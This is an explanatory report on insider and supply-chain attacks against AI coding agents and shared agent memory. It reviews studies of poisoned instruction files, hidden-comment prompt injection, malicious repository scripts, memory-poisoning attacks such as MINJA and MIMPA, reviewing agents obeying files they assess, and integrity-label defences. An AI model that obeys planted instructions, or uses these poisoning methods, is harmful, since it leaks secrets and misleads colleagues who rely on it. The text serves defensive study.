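The agent's software does not enforce any of this text. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) separates four layers of control: instructions, permission rules, sandboxing (which restricts what a program can reach) and isolation by the operating system. Only the instructions are advisory. Managed policy, which administrators set and individual users cannot switch off, sits above all four. Editing an instruction file therefore lets Dan change what the agent tries to do, but not what it can do. This limit provides only partial protection, because a useful coding agent needs permission to change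 code and run commands.

Some configuration files run commands without involving a model. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* warns that editors and package managers may run these commands as soon as a developer opens a folder or installs the project's dependencies.

Agents also read issues (bug reports and requests), comments and README files. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that a project's maintainers can attack visitors' agents through its README, while anyone with an account can attack the maintainers' agents through an issue on a public project. In July 2026, somebody filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. A hidden comment in the report instructed the project's agent to copy an access token to a place from which it could leak.

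Such attacks are rare in public repositories. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, more than half of them aimed at the maintainers' own agents, and four more in README files. They then replayed the attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

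This is weak evidence about insiders. Only colleagues can write in a company's private repository, so an instruction in an issue looks like a normal request. Its author has no need to hide it, so the search would have missed it.

### What the instruction files contain

Zarzycki's October 2026 census, which found instruction files in about a quarter of popular repositories, also examined the files' contents. A repository's set of instruction files has a median length of 818 words. On average, 52.6% of a set's statements are rules, 29.8% describe the project, and the rest are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Most sets have rules about the code (88.7%), the workflow (85.4%) and the agent's behaviour (79.3%).

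If Dan added a rule without explaining it, the rule would not stand out to a reviewer. Across the census, 74.0% of directives give no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of their directives.

The files also contain rules about the instruction files themselves in 52.7% of repositories, or 44.3% under a second way of sorting the statements. Models did the sorting, and a human reviewer agreed with their choice of subject area for only 43% to 50% of statements, so the breakdown is rough.

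A rule of this kind could include an instruction to keep the file up to date. In 36.4% of the sets, at least one later edit bears a coding agent's signature, and many tools leave no signature. An agent that has read Dan's line may be the next to rewrite the file, and could repeat his rule in new words under another developer's name. The census did not cover this kind of repetition. A rule that reserves changes for a certain team does not protect the file either, because the pull request that changes the file can also delete that rule.

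The census covers popular public projects. Nobody has done the same for private company repositories, where an insider would normally work.

### Written rules and enforced ones

A team could protect itself by moving its most important rules from the file into controls that the software enforces. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined how often Claude Code's built-in controls make this possible. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "never" and "must". A model classified 870 of them as security rules and checked whether a documented control could enforce each one without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages.

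A permission rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. The built-in controls can't enforce "never commit secrets or tokens" because they can recognize commands and file locations but cannot tell whether the text in a file is a secret. They also can't enforce conditions. For example, a control can block publishing altogether or ask for approval every time, but it can't allow publishing only when the team is preparing a release.

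Under the strictest standard, which required a control to cover the whole rule, 4.4% of the security rules had a match. Under a looser human standard, 14.3% did, and the model's count was 16.6%. The two practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both judged to be about security, so the spread comes mainly from the definition of a match. The extraction method also missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and the missed rules may differ from those it found.

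Some of what falls outside the 4.4% may still be protected, because teams can write their own checks, such as the familiar scanner that looks for passwords in new code. But Yan points out that the file doesn't show developers which rules are backed by a control.

An insider can also delete the unenforced rules, which adds no text for a detector to flag. Yan cites earlier work in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

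Insiders can also tamper with enforced controls if these are stored in the same repository. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) mentions a permission file that a project kept with its code. The file let the agent use a shell tool, which a maintainer warned that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection. Someone who can edit such a file can loosen the control directly. Managed policy is safer here because it comes from administrators rather than the project.

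### Running code from a poisoned repository

Zhu and colleagues tested the most direct danger, that an agent runs a malicious script somebody has added to the project. They assumed an attacker who can change any file, through a pull request or by taking over a contributor's account, but does not know what the developer will ask the agent to do. The script tried to send a secret file to an outside server. In half the trials the script was in plain view in a build or test file, and in the other half that file called a second script stored deeper in the project.

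They used 20 real repositories, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. For each one they varied the task, the wording of the request and the skills or rules supplied to the agent:

4 tasks × 4 wordings × 3 sets of skills or rules × 20 repositories × 2 hiding places = 1,920 runs

The main agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, running without human approval of its actions. An attack counted as successful if a mock server received the secret. A second model judged whether the agent had warned the user, and human reviewers who checked 192 runs found the same overall warning rate.

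| Task | Attack succeeded (%) | Agent warned the user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5 | 9.4 |
| Install and build the project | 24.9 | 34.9 |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6 | 1.3 |

The attack succeeded more than five times as often when the developer asked for a test run as when they asked for a bug fix. Agents fixing bugs often had no reason to run the poisoned file. The gap between testing and installing has a different cause. In the runs without added skills or rules, agents that had read the poisoned file ran the script 51.3% of the time when testing and 26.4% when installing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat build files as something to inspect and test files as something to run.

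Reading the file first does seem to help agents avoid the attack during installation. The published rates imply that the attack succeeded in about half of the roughly 22 installation runs in which the agent never opened the poisoned file. Installing a project can presumably run the file even if the agent hasn't read it.

To vary the wording of the tasks, the researchers collected 1,296 prompts from screenshots on social media, kept 635 and sorted them into 15 styles. They then had a model rewrite the tasks in three of those styles. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the plain request, 26.5% with a vague request full of typing errors, 21.1% with a chatty one and 20.5% with a very short, indirect one.

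Only the short style showed a statistically significant difference from the plain one (p = 0.036), and that is weak evidence when three styles are compared. With short requests, the attack's success rate fell from about 29% to 13% for installation and from 51% to 42% for test runs, but rose slightly for bug fixes and features.

The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the effect of short requests. A vague request may make the agent explore more and find the poisoned file, or it may make the agent do less. The second explanation fits the data better. Agents read the poisoned file about equally often with plain and short requests, and short requests did not produce more warnings. In one matched pair of runs, the agent with the plain request made 52 tool calls and reached the poisoned tests, while the agent with the short request made 37 and stopped before reaching them.

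Writing short requests is no defence. With short requests, the agent completed 54.7% of tasks, down from 62.3%, and the share of runs that were both successful and safe fell from 42.5% to 40.5%.

Security rules in the agent's instructions did not help much either. They raised the warning rate from 10.1% with ordinary skills to 14.8%, but the attack still succeeded in 22.3% of runs, almost the same as the 22.6% with no skills or rules. The agent often gave its warning after the script had run.

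Without added skills or rules, attacks on Codex succeeded about as often with the newer GPT-5.5 (23.0% of runs) as with GPT-5.4 (22.6%). The rate was only 7.7% when GPT-5.4 ran in a different agent, OpenCode, and 6.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The software around the model may therefore matter more than the model. But in the study's list of runs, Claude Code completed none of its 610 tasks, and Codex's completion rate is 36.8% for runs that another table lists at 64.3%. At least some of this must be a scoring error. If OpenCode and Claude Code really did stop early, they would also have run fewer poisoned files.

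A developer who ran the same tests by hand would have triggered the same script, and the study did not compare agents with humans. It measures how often agents fail to catch malicious code, not how readily they obey a bad rule. On obedience to bad rules, Nakibly and Babo cite earlier experiments that used poisoned rule files to take over AI coding editors, with success rates of up to 84%.

### Who checks changes to instruction files

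Tests can reject faulty code, but no test can show that a sentence in an instruction file is true or necessary. Yang, He and Zhou therefore call review the only quality gate for these files. They measured how well review works in 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 public repositories.

Only 792 of the pull requests, or 27.6%, received a comment that raised a real concern about the instruction file. In 949 others, reviewers discussed the rest of the change and ignored the file. One reason is that 69.0% of the pull requests also changed other files, typically four, as Dan's would if he slipped his line into an unrelated fix. The true rate of review may be lower, because the study included only pull requests on which someone other than the author, or a bot, had commented.

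Among review comments about the instruction file, 18.9% of those by people were bare approvals such as "looks good to me", while 39.5% of those by AI reviewers only summarized the change. In 148 pull requests, an AI wrote the change and only an AI reviewed it.

The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the full repositories and checked whether they would raise the same 1,912 concerns that people had raised. OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro raised 75 of them, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised 62, and Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 25. Together, the three reviewers raised 6.9% of the concerns. OpenCode and Claude Code each raised one of the 38 security concerns, and Codex raised none.

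These scores probably understate what the reviewers can do. A reviewer got no credit for a valid concern that people had missed, and nearly a third of the Codex reviews were very short dismissals, which suggests that it did little analysis. The concerns were also about ordinary flaws, such as missing steps and outdated commands. No study has planted malicious rules in instruction files and counted how many reviewers caught them, so neither the 27.6% nor the 6.9% is a detection rate for sabotage.

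AI reviewers do far better with code than with written rules. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 bugs that other agents had planted. A reviewer can test suspicious code by running it, but it can't run a rule about which payments need a check.

A more serious problem is that the reviewing agent may load the proposed instruction file as its own instructions. Yang, He and Zhou saw reviewing agents obey the rules they were supposed to assess. Dan could exploit this by adding a line addressed to the reviewer. The obvious remedy is to have the agent follow the old version of the file and treat the new one only as text to examine, though the study did not test this.

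Nakibly and Babo found that projects coordinate their own agents through hidden notes in issues and pull requests, and that this use grew fivefold in four months. In ten projects, they found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a bypassed check. If an agent relies on such a note, any colleague who can comment can forge one by typing the same text.

Following ordinary separation of duties, someone other than the author should have to approve every change to an instruction file, a skill or an agent's permission settings. The approver should know what the agents can do, which the person reviewing the surrounding code may not. Putting these edits in their own pull request would also prevent the problem seen in the 949 cases where reviewers looked only at the other files. None of the studies measured how many projects require either step.

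### Stolen accounts and over-permissive tokens

An outsider with a developer's stolen account can propose changes under a name that colleagues trust. Access tokens, which let software act on a repository, are just as useful to an attacker if they grant too many permissions.

In the best-known case, in July 2025, somebody used an over-permissive GitHub token to add a prompt to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version before noticing, and later reported that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running. As with the Grok prompt changes, the organization's review process failed to stop the edit, though in this case the culprit was not an employee.

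Smith (2026), in *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point*, describes two campaigns from that year, Gheist and Testmetest, in which attackers used stolen developer credentials to take secrets and compromise automated workflows. Smith identifies the configuration of AI coding assistants as one of the blind spots. Miasma, a worm also from 2026, targeted that configuration directly. According to SafeDep, it connected a single malicious program to seven configuration files, including those for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, so that opening an infected project could be enough to run the program.

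In October 2026, the security company Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained an instruction to install a known malicious package (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The company stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file got there. In its own tests, similar files took over Codex and Claude Code. The incident is good evidence that attackers have started to write instruction files, but this file was not in a repository and nobody had reviewed it.

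A week later, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension stayed in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor for about 11 hours (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026). That attack replaced part of the agent's software, which an insider who can only edit a shared store cannot do.

None of these is a confirmed case of an employee poisoning their own company's instruction file. The stolen accounts are still a reason not to rely too heavily on review, because if one account can both propose and merge a change, anyone with its password can bypass a colleague's review.

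## Shared agent memory and the loss of authorship

Dan needs a colleague to merge his line into an instruction file, but he may not need anyone's approval to put a false claim into an agent's memory, because the agent writes the entries itself. Suppose Dan loses his permission to edit the wiki, but the support department's assistant still saves what staff tell it and uses it to answer everyone. Dan mentions in a chat that the refund limit is now 2,000 euros. The assistant saves this as useful, and a week later it gives Maria that figure. The log lists the assistant's account as the author of the entry.

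This makes the assistant another confused deputy, because it can write to the memory directly and Dan can't.

### How a conversation becomes a memory

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways an agent can come to save a memory: a user asks it to, it summarizes a conversation on its own, it comes across something while working, or another agent shares a memory with it. Someone knowingly asks for the entry only in the first case.

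Some memories are facts or preferences. Others are records of finished tasks, containing the request and the steps the agent took, which the agent later uses as examples. *SMSR* (2026) points out that attackers can exploit the same reuse that makes these records useful.

Workplace chat is an obvious setting for this kind of manipulation. *MemPoison* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Tag, a Slack agent that serves everyone in a channel and builds a memory of their discussions. A message from any member, or from a stolen account, can influence what the agent tells the others.

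Microsoft defines AI memory poisoning as the work of "an external actor", which excludes an insider like Dan. But who employs the attacker matters less than the delay between planting an item and its effect. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, who says an assistant may act on a planted item "weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with".

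### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can poison a shared memory without access to it. The attack, MINJA, works on agents that store each request with their own reasoning and retrieve the three to five most similar records when a new request arrives.

The attacker wants the agent to confuse two things, for example to look up patient B's prescriptions when a doctor asks about patient A. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false reason to look under B. The agent does so and stores the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions, including less of the false reason each time. The agent keeps making the substitution because it retrieves its own earlier mistakes as examples. The final records contain a harmless question followed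 by faulty reasoning in the agent's own words.

Dong and colleagues tried this on a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a poisoned record. When other users later asked about the chosen patient, drug, product or term, the agents reproduced the attacker's reasoning for an average of 76.8% of questions. This second rate ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

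The tests used small memories. In the medical and shopping tests, the attacker asked 15 questions and other users asked 50, so 23% of the questions came from the attacker. One employee in a busy department would account for a smaller share, but that may not prevent the attack. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but on drugs and products it stayed above 80%.

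Screening the questions worked only for an attack the defenders already knew about. A prompt written to catch this substitution flagged 131 of 135 attack questions about patient numbers but none of the 135 attack questions in the shop. A general prompt about risky questions caught 123 of the 135 on patient numbers, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

### Microsoft's email assistant

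In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues). The paper includes a case study of an email assistant that chose what to store in its memory. The team sent the assistant one email with a planted instruction to forward future messages about the company's code to an outside address. They then sent ten ordinary emails about code, and the assistant leaked four of them.

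In the other six cases, the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. The researchers changed its system prompt to encourage it to check, and the attack's success rate rose above 80%. Ten emails are too few for a precise rate, but any developer might make the same change to improve the assistant. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found more generally that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily do better on long tasks but are also easier to poison.

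The published example email appears to come from a colleague at the same company, and an insider already has a company address. The assistant kept handling unrelated mail normally, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Later work suggests that the problem has persisted since GPT-4o. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store invented facts about their users. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the company's red team saw memory poisoning "at high frequency" during a year of tests on deployed systems, but gives no counts.

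### How a claim loses its author

If the memory read "Dan said in chat that the limit is 2,000 euros", Maria could ask Dan, or wonder why a contractor was announcing policy. Memory software tends to drop "Dan said in chat" because its designers want short entries that are easy to find. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) explains that hedges, names and dates are the words such a system can most easily do without. It cites an earlier study in which 55% of memories drawn from hearsay in conversations no longer showed that they were hearsay, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email.

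Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a casual remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both rewrote it as a plain fact every time, while a simpler memory that kept the original wording never did.

Kwon then gave five models different versions of the claim and had them decide on Alice's requests for access. With the plain statement, each model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding that a user had said so made little or no difference for four models but lowered the rate to 47% for Claude Haiku. Saying that Alice was "probably" an administrator lowered the rate to zero for the two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the others. The models therefore responded mainly to how confident the sentence sounded and much less to who had said it.

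These tests are small and artificial, but they suggest that keeping the author's name in the text would not be enough. Keeping the original doubt would help with honest mistakes, as when Alice was once an administrator and nobody updated the memory when that changed, but it would not stop Dan, who can state his lie with complete confidence.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested the loss of authorship on a larger scale. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated a fact or decision. In the other, the same claim came from a source that had no right to decide the matter, such as an outside report. They call it a false upgrade when

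U(*m*) ⊄ P(*s*)

where, in simplified notation, U(*m*) is the set of uses that the stored text *m* implies and P(*s*) is the set of uses that its source *s* permits. A report that the limit has changed permits the agent to mention the report. It doesn't permit the agent to pay out 2,000 euros.

In the study, false upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of seven memory-writing methods and seven models. The remaining combination had none because it never stored the doubtful claims. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of those claims, stored 8.2% with their status intact and upgraded 17.8%. So when a system stored a doubtful claim, it upgraded it about two-thirds of the time (17.8/26.0).

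In the next test, agents received the stripped memories and a task that depended on them. They acted on the claim in 50.3% of the cases where they should not have and 49.4% of the cases where they should have, so they evidently could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the text lowered the rate of unwarranted action only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label for what the memory could authorize, much like an integrity level, lowered it to 2.7%.

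A model can also assign these labels automatically. In a complete system, from conversation to action, automatic labels reduced unauthorized actions from 59 in 350 to none, with almost no change in the number of legitimate tasks completed (139 without labels, 140 with them). This is the most encouraging result on agent memory, but it would not stop Dan. Whatever the user says counts as authorized, and whatever a tool returns counts as unendorsed, which is sensible for an assistant with one user. In a shared memory, Dan is a user too, so his claim about refunds would get the highest label. To prevent this, the label would have to depend on which user was speaking and what that person is allowed to decide.

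An organization can't reconstruct where a memory entry came from if nobody recorded it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the evidence and any later changes. For a shared assistant, the agent's name is nearly useless because it is the same on every entry, so the record also needs the user's name. Even then, the record may be incomplete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that the citations an agent attaches to a memory may cover only part of its history.

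### A false claim in a successful record

Losing the author's name can make a lie more persuasive as well as harder to trace. Ahn and Chang (2026) tested this in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* with a team of three agents, one of them malicious. The agents answer a multiple-choice question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. If the team is right, the system saves the whole discussion. Before the agents start a new question, the system gives all of them the three saved discussions most similar to that question.

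In the attack Ahn and Chang call MIMPA, the malicious agent can't write to the memory directly. It knows a future question and the wrong answer it wants the team to give, but not the right answer. It helps the team answer up to three earlier questions correctly, and each time it adds a false note about the future question. The note describes a specific case and presents the false claim as a correction to outdated guidance for that case only. Because the team gets the earlier question right, the system saves the note as part of a success.

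The experiments used 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which requires reasoning; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. The main model was GPT-5.4-nano. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the team switched to the attacker's answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly without an attack. The structured memory is G-Memory, an existing system that also extracts general lessons from past discussions.

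| Memory and attack | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: claim stated directly, no stored record | 3.6 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
| Basic: stored record, attacker absent | 22.9 | 60.2 | 49.3 |
| Basic: stored record, attacker present | 32.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Structured: claim stated directly, no stored record | 2.5 | 25.3 | 10.5 |
| Structured: stored record, attacker absent | 9.9 | 13.9 | 18.4 |
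| Structured: stored record, attacker present | 22.2 | 34.2 | 39.5 |

The other agents usually argued against the malicious agent's claim and won when it was made openly, but they often accepted the claim when they found it in a stored record of a past success, even if it contradicted what they knew. In one MMLU-Pro question, an agent correctly calculated a price of $4,210.78 and then chose $4,738.42 because the stored note matched the case.

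The comparison between the first and third rows is somewhat unfair, because the stored note also explains when the correction applies and the direct claim doesn't. When Ahn and Chang tested a stored note containing only the correction, it still succeeded on 20.5%, 56.6% and 55.2% of the questions, so most of the difference remains. Some of that remaining difference comes from the system, which presented every record to the agents as having reached "a verified successful outcome". That was true of the team's answer but not of the note.

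For an agent-written memory, the earlier product of retrieval and belief needs another factor, because the system first has to save the text:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, given stored) × P(influence, given retrieved)

On MMLU-Pro with the basic memory, this gives 0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380 = 0.325. The table shows each stage in percent.

| Memory and benchmark | Stored | Retrieved | Influenced the answer |
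|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, MMLU-Pro | 98.8 | 86.6 | 38.0 |
| Basic, TruthfulQA | 100.0 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| Basic, MedMCQA | 98.5 | 100.0 | 80.3 |
| Structured, MMLU-Pro | 95.1 | 55.8 | 41.9 |
| Structured, TruthfulQA | 98.7 | 51.3 | 67.5 |
| Structured, MedMCQA | 94.7 | 58.3 | 71.4 |

The note was almost always saved. Checking that the team's answer was right did not keep the note out, because the note was about something else. Influence was weakest on MMLU-Pro, where agents could work out the answer themselves. This fits the earlier finding that agents reject false claims they can check.

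Retrieval was easy with the basic memory because it held at most ten discussions and returned three. Even an attacker who picked three of the ten earlier questions at random would have a 70.8% chance, or 1 − (7 choose 3)/(10 choose 3), of including at least one of the three most similar. A real memory with thousands of entries should be harder to exploit. The structured memory returned only one discussion, which may explain much of its lower retrieval rate. With that memory, the stored note without the attacker also did worse on TruthfulQA (13.9%) than a direct claim (25.3%), so a stored record is not always more persuasive than a claim made during the discussion.

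### The auditing agent

Ahn and Chang had a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the discussions afterwards and flag suspicious behaviour. They counted an attack as successful only if that model flagged neither the target discussion nor any of the three earlier ones. With the basic memory, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA and from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA. With the structured memory, it fell to 7.4%, 17.7% and 27.6% on the same three benchmarks, respectively.

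These figures overstate the auditor's usefulness, because a flag on the target discussion comes after the team has given its wrong answer. To prevent the damage, the auditor has to notice the note when the malicious agent plants it. With the basic memory, it did so in 27.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro, 33.7% on TruthfulQA and only 3.0% on MedMCQA, where spotting the lie takes medical knowledge. The researchers audited only discussions from the attack, so they did not measure how often the auditor would flag honest ones.

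### From malicious agents to malicious employees

Dan could do much the same in a system like SAP's, where developers approve lessons that agents then rewrite and share. He could contribute a correct fix for a real problem and add a false remark about something else. Colleagues would see that the fix works. The false remark could keep influencing their assistants after he leaves, since the stored records worked even when the attacker was absent.

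Other parts of the experiment are less like a real office. The attacker was an agent that followed a fixed template, and it had the exact order of the questions and the one to corrupt. Dan doesn't know the order, but he hardly needs to, because somebody will eventually ask about refunds. A company also seldom has an answer key for deciding which discussions to save, and its staff ask open questions rather than multiple-choice ones.

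GPT-5.4-nano is a small model, but the attack also worked on Gemma4-31B, the only other model in the study. Gemma4-31B was harder to persuade directly, with success rates of 2.1% to 7.6%, but the rates rose to 87.8% to 92.6% with a stored record and the attacker present. Neither is among the strongest current models, so the study does not show how well stronger models would resist this attack.

MINJA used older models, but its attacker was more like an employee, an ordinary user who types questions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls earlier memory attacks that require a user's login impractical, but every employee who uses the assistant has a login.

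### Separating memory by user or team

If each employee's assistant keeps its own memory, Maria's assistant can't retrieve what Dan told his. This is the most direct protection against MINJA, which depends on a shared memory. An attacker can still get around it by taking over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues point out, but stealing Maria's password is much harder for Dan than chatting with an assistant, and it gives him access only to her memory.

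An attacker can also plant an instruction in a shared file. In the attack that *MemPoison* describes, the victim's assistant reads the file and saves the instruction to a private memory. The assistant may then copy the instruction into new files that other people's assistants read, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes.

A company that separates its assistants' memories also loses the benefit it wanted from sharing them, since a developer's assistant could no longer learn from a problem that a colleague solved last week. Separating memory by team is a compromise that keeps Dan's claim away from the finance department, but Maria works in support and would still get it.

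The boundaries also have to hold when an agent summarizes notes. A lesson merged from several people's notes has no single owner, and the software may save it where more people can use it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that a shared write should never silently widen the group that an entry can reach. Under that rule, a remark from Dan's private chat would stay in his own memory store unless someone deliberately shared it.

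Sometimes the boundary has to depend on what an entry is about. Bryan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps with performance reviews using feedback from coworkers. An employee with too much access adds several glowing comments about their own work, and the assistant produces a more favorable review. Separating memory by team would not help, because the employee and the manager are on the same team. The company would have to stop employees from adding feedback about themselves.

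## Controlling who may write what agents rely on

A rule that stops employees from adding feedback about themselves limits writing rather than reading. Computer scientists developed general rules of this kind in the 1970s and 1980s. These rules apply well to an agent that reads a wiki, and several recent defences build directly on them.

### Biba's integrity levels

In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, a research organization that works for the US government, discussed a database of interstate transport routes. Anyone could safely read it, but military planners would depend on it in a national emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. The military's secrecy levels could not express this, so Biba proposed separate integrity levels for people, programs and records. A record's level depends on how much damage a false version could do, and a person's level depends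 on how much the organization trusts them not to tamper.

Biba wanted to stop indirect attacks as well as direct ones, and compared the indirect ones to poison hidden in food. Dan's false refund limit is an indirect attack because he never touches the refund tool and only changes a page that the agent later relies on.

Under Biba's best-known rules, the strict policy, a program *s* can read a record *o* only if the record is at least as trustworthy as the program, meaning that their integrity levels satisfy *i*(*o*) ≥ *i*(*s*). It can change the record only if the record is no more trustworthy than the program, meaning that *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*). Text from a low-level page therefore cannot reach a high-level record through any chain of programs.

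The low-water-mark policy lets the program read anything but lowers its level to match:

*i*(*s*) after reading = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*))

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to agents by barring a model that has read untrusted data from authorizing important actions. Biba thought the policy awkward in practice. A program that reads the wrong file can lose access it needs for its work, and only a restart restores its integrity level. For an agent, a restart would mean a new conversation without the page.

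A third set of rules, the ring policy, keeps levels fixed and lets a program read anything, but the program can still change only records at or below its own level. This is convenient, but the program has to check whether what it reads is sound. The models in the code-database tests accepted almost every convincing false record, so they are poorly suited to making that check.

### Clark and Wilson's controlled transactions

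Ten years later, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had followed the military's interest in secrecy and neglected the integrity that businesses need. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they based their policy on well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

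In a well-formed transaction, staff change important records only through an approved procedure that checks the input and keeps the records consistent. For example, a bookkeeper can't type in a new balance but can enter a payment, and the software adjusts both accounts. Separation of duties divides a job so that nobody can complete it alone, as when one person orders goods and another approves the invoice. A procedure also has to check information from outside before it can enter the controlled records.

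### A change of bank details

Suppose an agent in the accounts department maintains the supplier records. Only finance managers can edit the payment policy, which explains how to change a supplier's bank details. Anyone in the company can edit the wiki page of supplier contacts. An employee named Dan replaces a cleaning company's account number on that page with a friend's. A clerk then asks the agent to make sure the cleaning company's details are current. The payment policy and the supplier records have a high integrity level, and the wiki page has a low one.

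| Rule | Can the agent read the policy? | Can it read the wiki page? | Can it change the bank details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy, high-level agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strict policy, low-level agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low-water mark, agent starts high | Yes | Yes | Only before it reads the page |
| Ring policy, high-level agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clark and Wilson | Yes | Yes | Only through the approved procedure |

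The company would need two agents under the strict policy, one that reads everything and answers questions and another that reads only approved sources and changes records. With the low-water mark, one agent can do both jobs, but it has to change records before it reads any unapproved source.

Dan's attack succeeds under the ring policy if the agent treats the page as true. ServiceNow's agents worked much like agents under that policy, because they kept an administrator's permissions after reading a ticket an ordinary user had written.

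Under Clark and Wilson's approach, the agent can propose Dan's number but can't write it into the record. The procedure might require a clerk to call the cleaning company on a phone number already on file, and a second person to approve the change. The call checks whether Dan's number is right, while Biba's levels only record how far to trust its source.

Biba's rules let a malicious finance manager write a false procedure into the payment policy, and every agent may then rely on it. Separation of duties would stop a manager acting alone, but not one with an accomplice who approves the change.

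### Labels inside the agent

Information-flow control applies Biba's idea inside the agent by labelling data and tracking the labels as the agent works. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from reaching the wrong people, from integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions. Integrity labels matter most against a poisoned entry.

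In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. Software around each tool labels the results as they arrive, field by field if necessary. When the agent combines trusted and untrusted data, the result counts as untrusted. The model's output gets the lowest trust level of anything in its prompt, because nobody can reliably tell which part of the prompt influenced it. Before each tool call, ordinary software outside the model checks the labels against a policy and blocks the call if it violates the policy.

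This is the low-water mark again, and it would soon lock the agent out of most of its tools. FIDES avoids some of this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. It stores a wiki page in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. If a task requires reading the text, such as summarizing it, FIDES gives the text to a second model that has no tools.

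A label can also list everyone who could have written the data. If Dan and Maria can edit one page, and Maria and a finance manager can edit another, an answer based on both pages gets a label with all three names. Such labels suit the insider problem better than "trusted" and "untrusted", which treat all colleagues alike. A company could then allow a change of bank details only if everyone on the label has permission to make one. That would enforce the National Cyber Security Centre's rule about limiting a model's privileges to those of its sources, but an agent could then do almost nothing based on a page with many editors. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list writers but tested only "trusted" and "untrusted" labels.

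### Attacks stopped and work lost

The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with instructions planted in the data. With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding untrusted text without blocking any tool calls reduced this to 21, and blocking calls by label reduced it to zero.

The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking.

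| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

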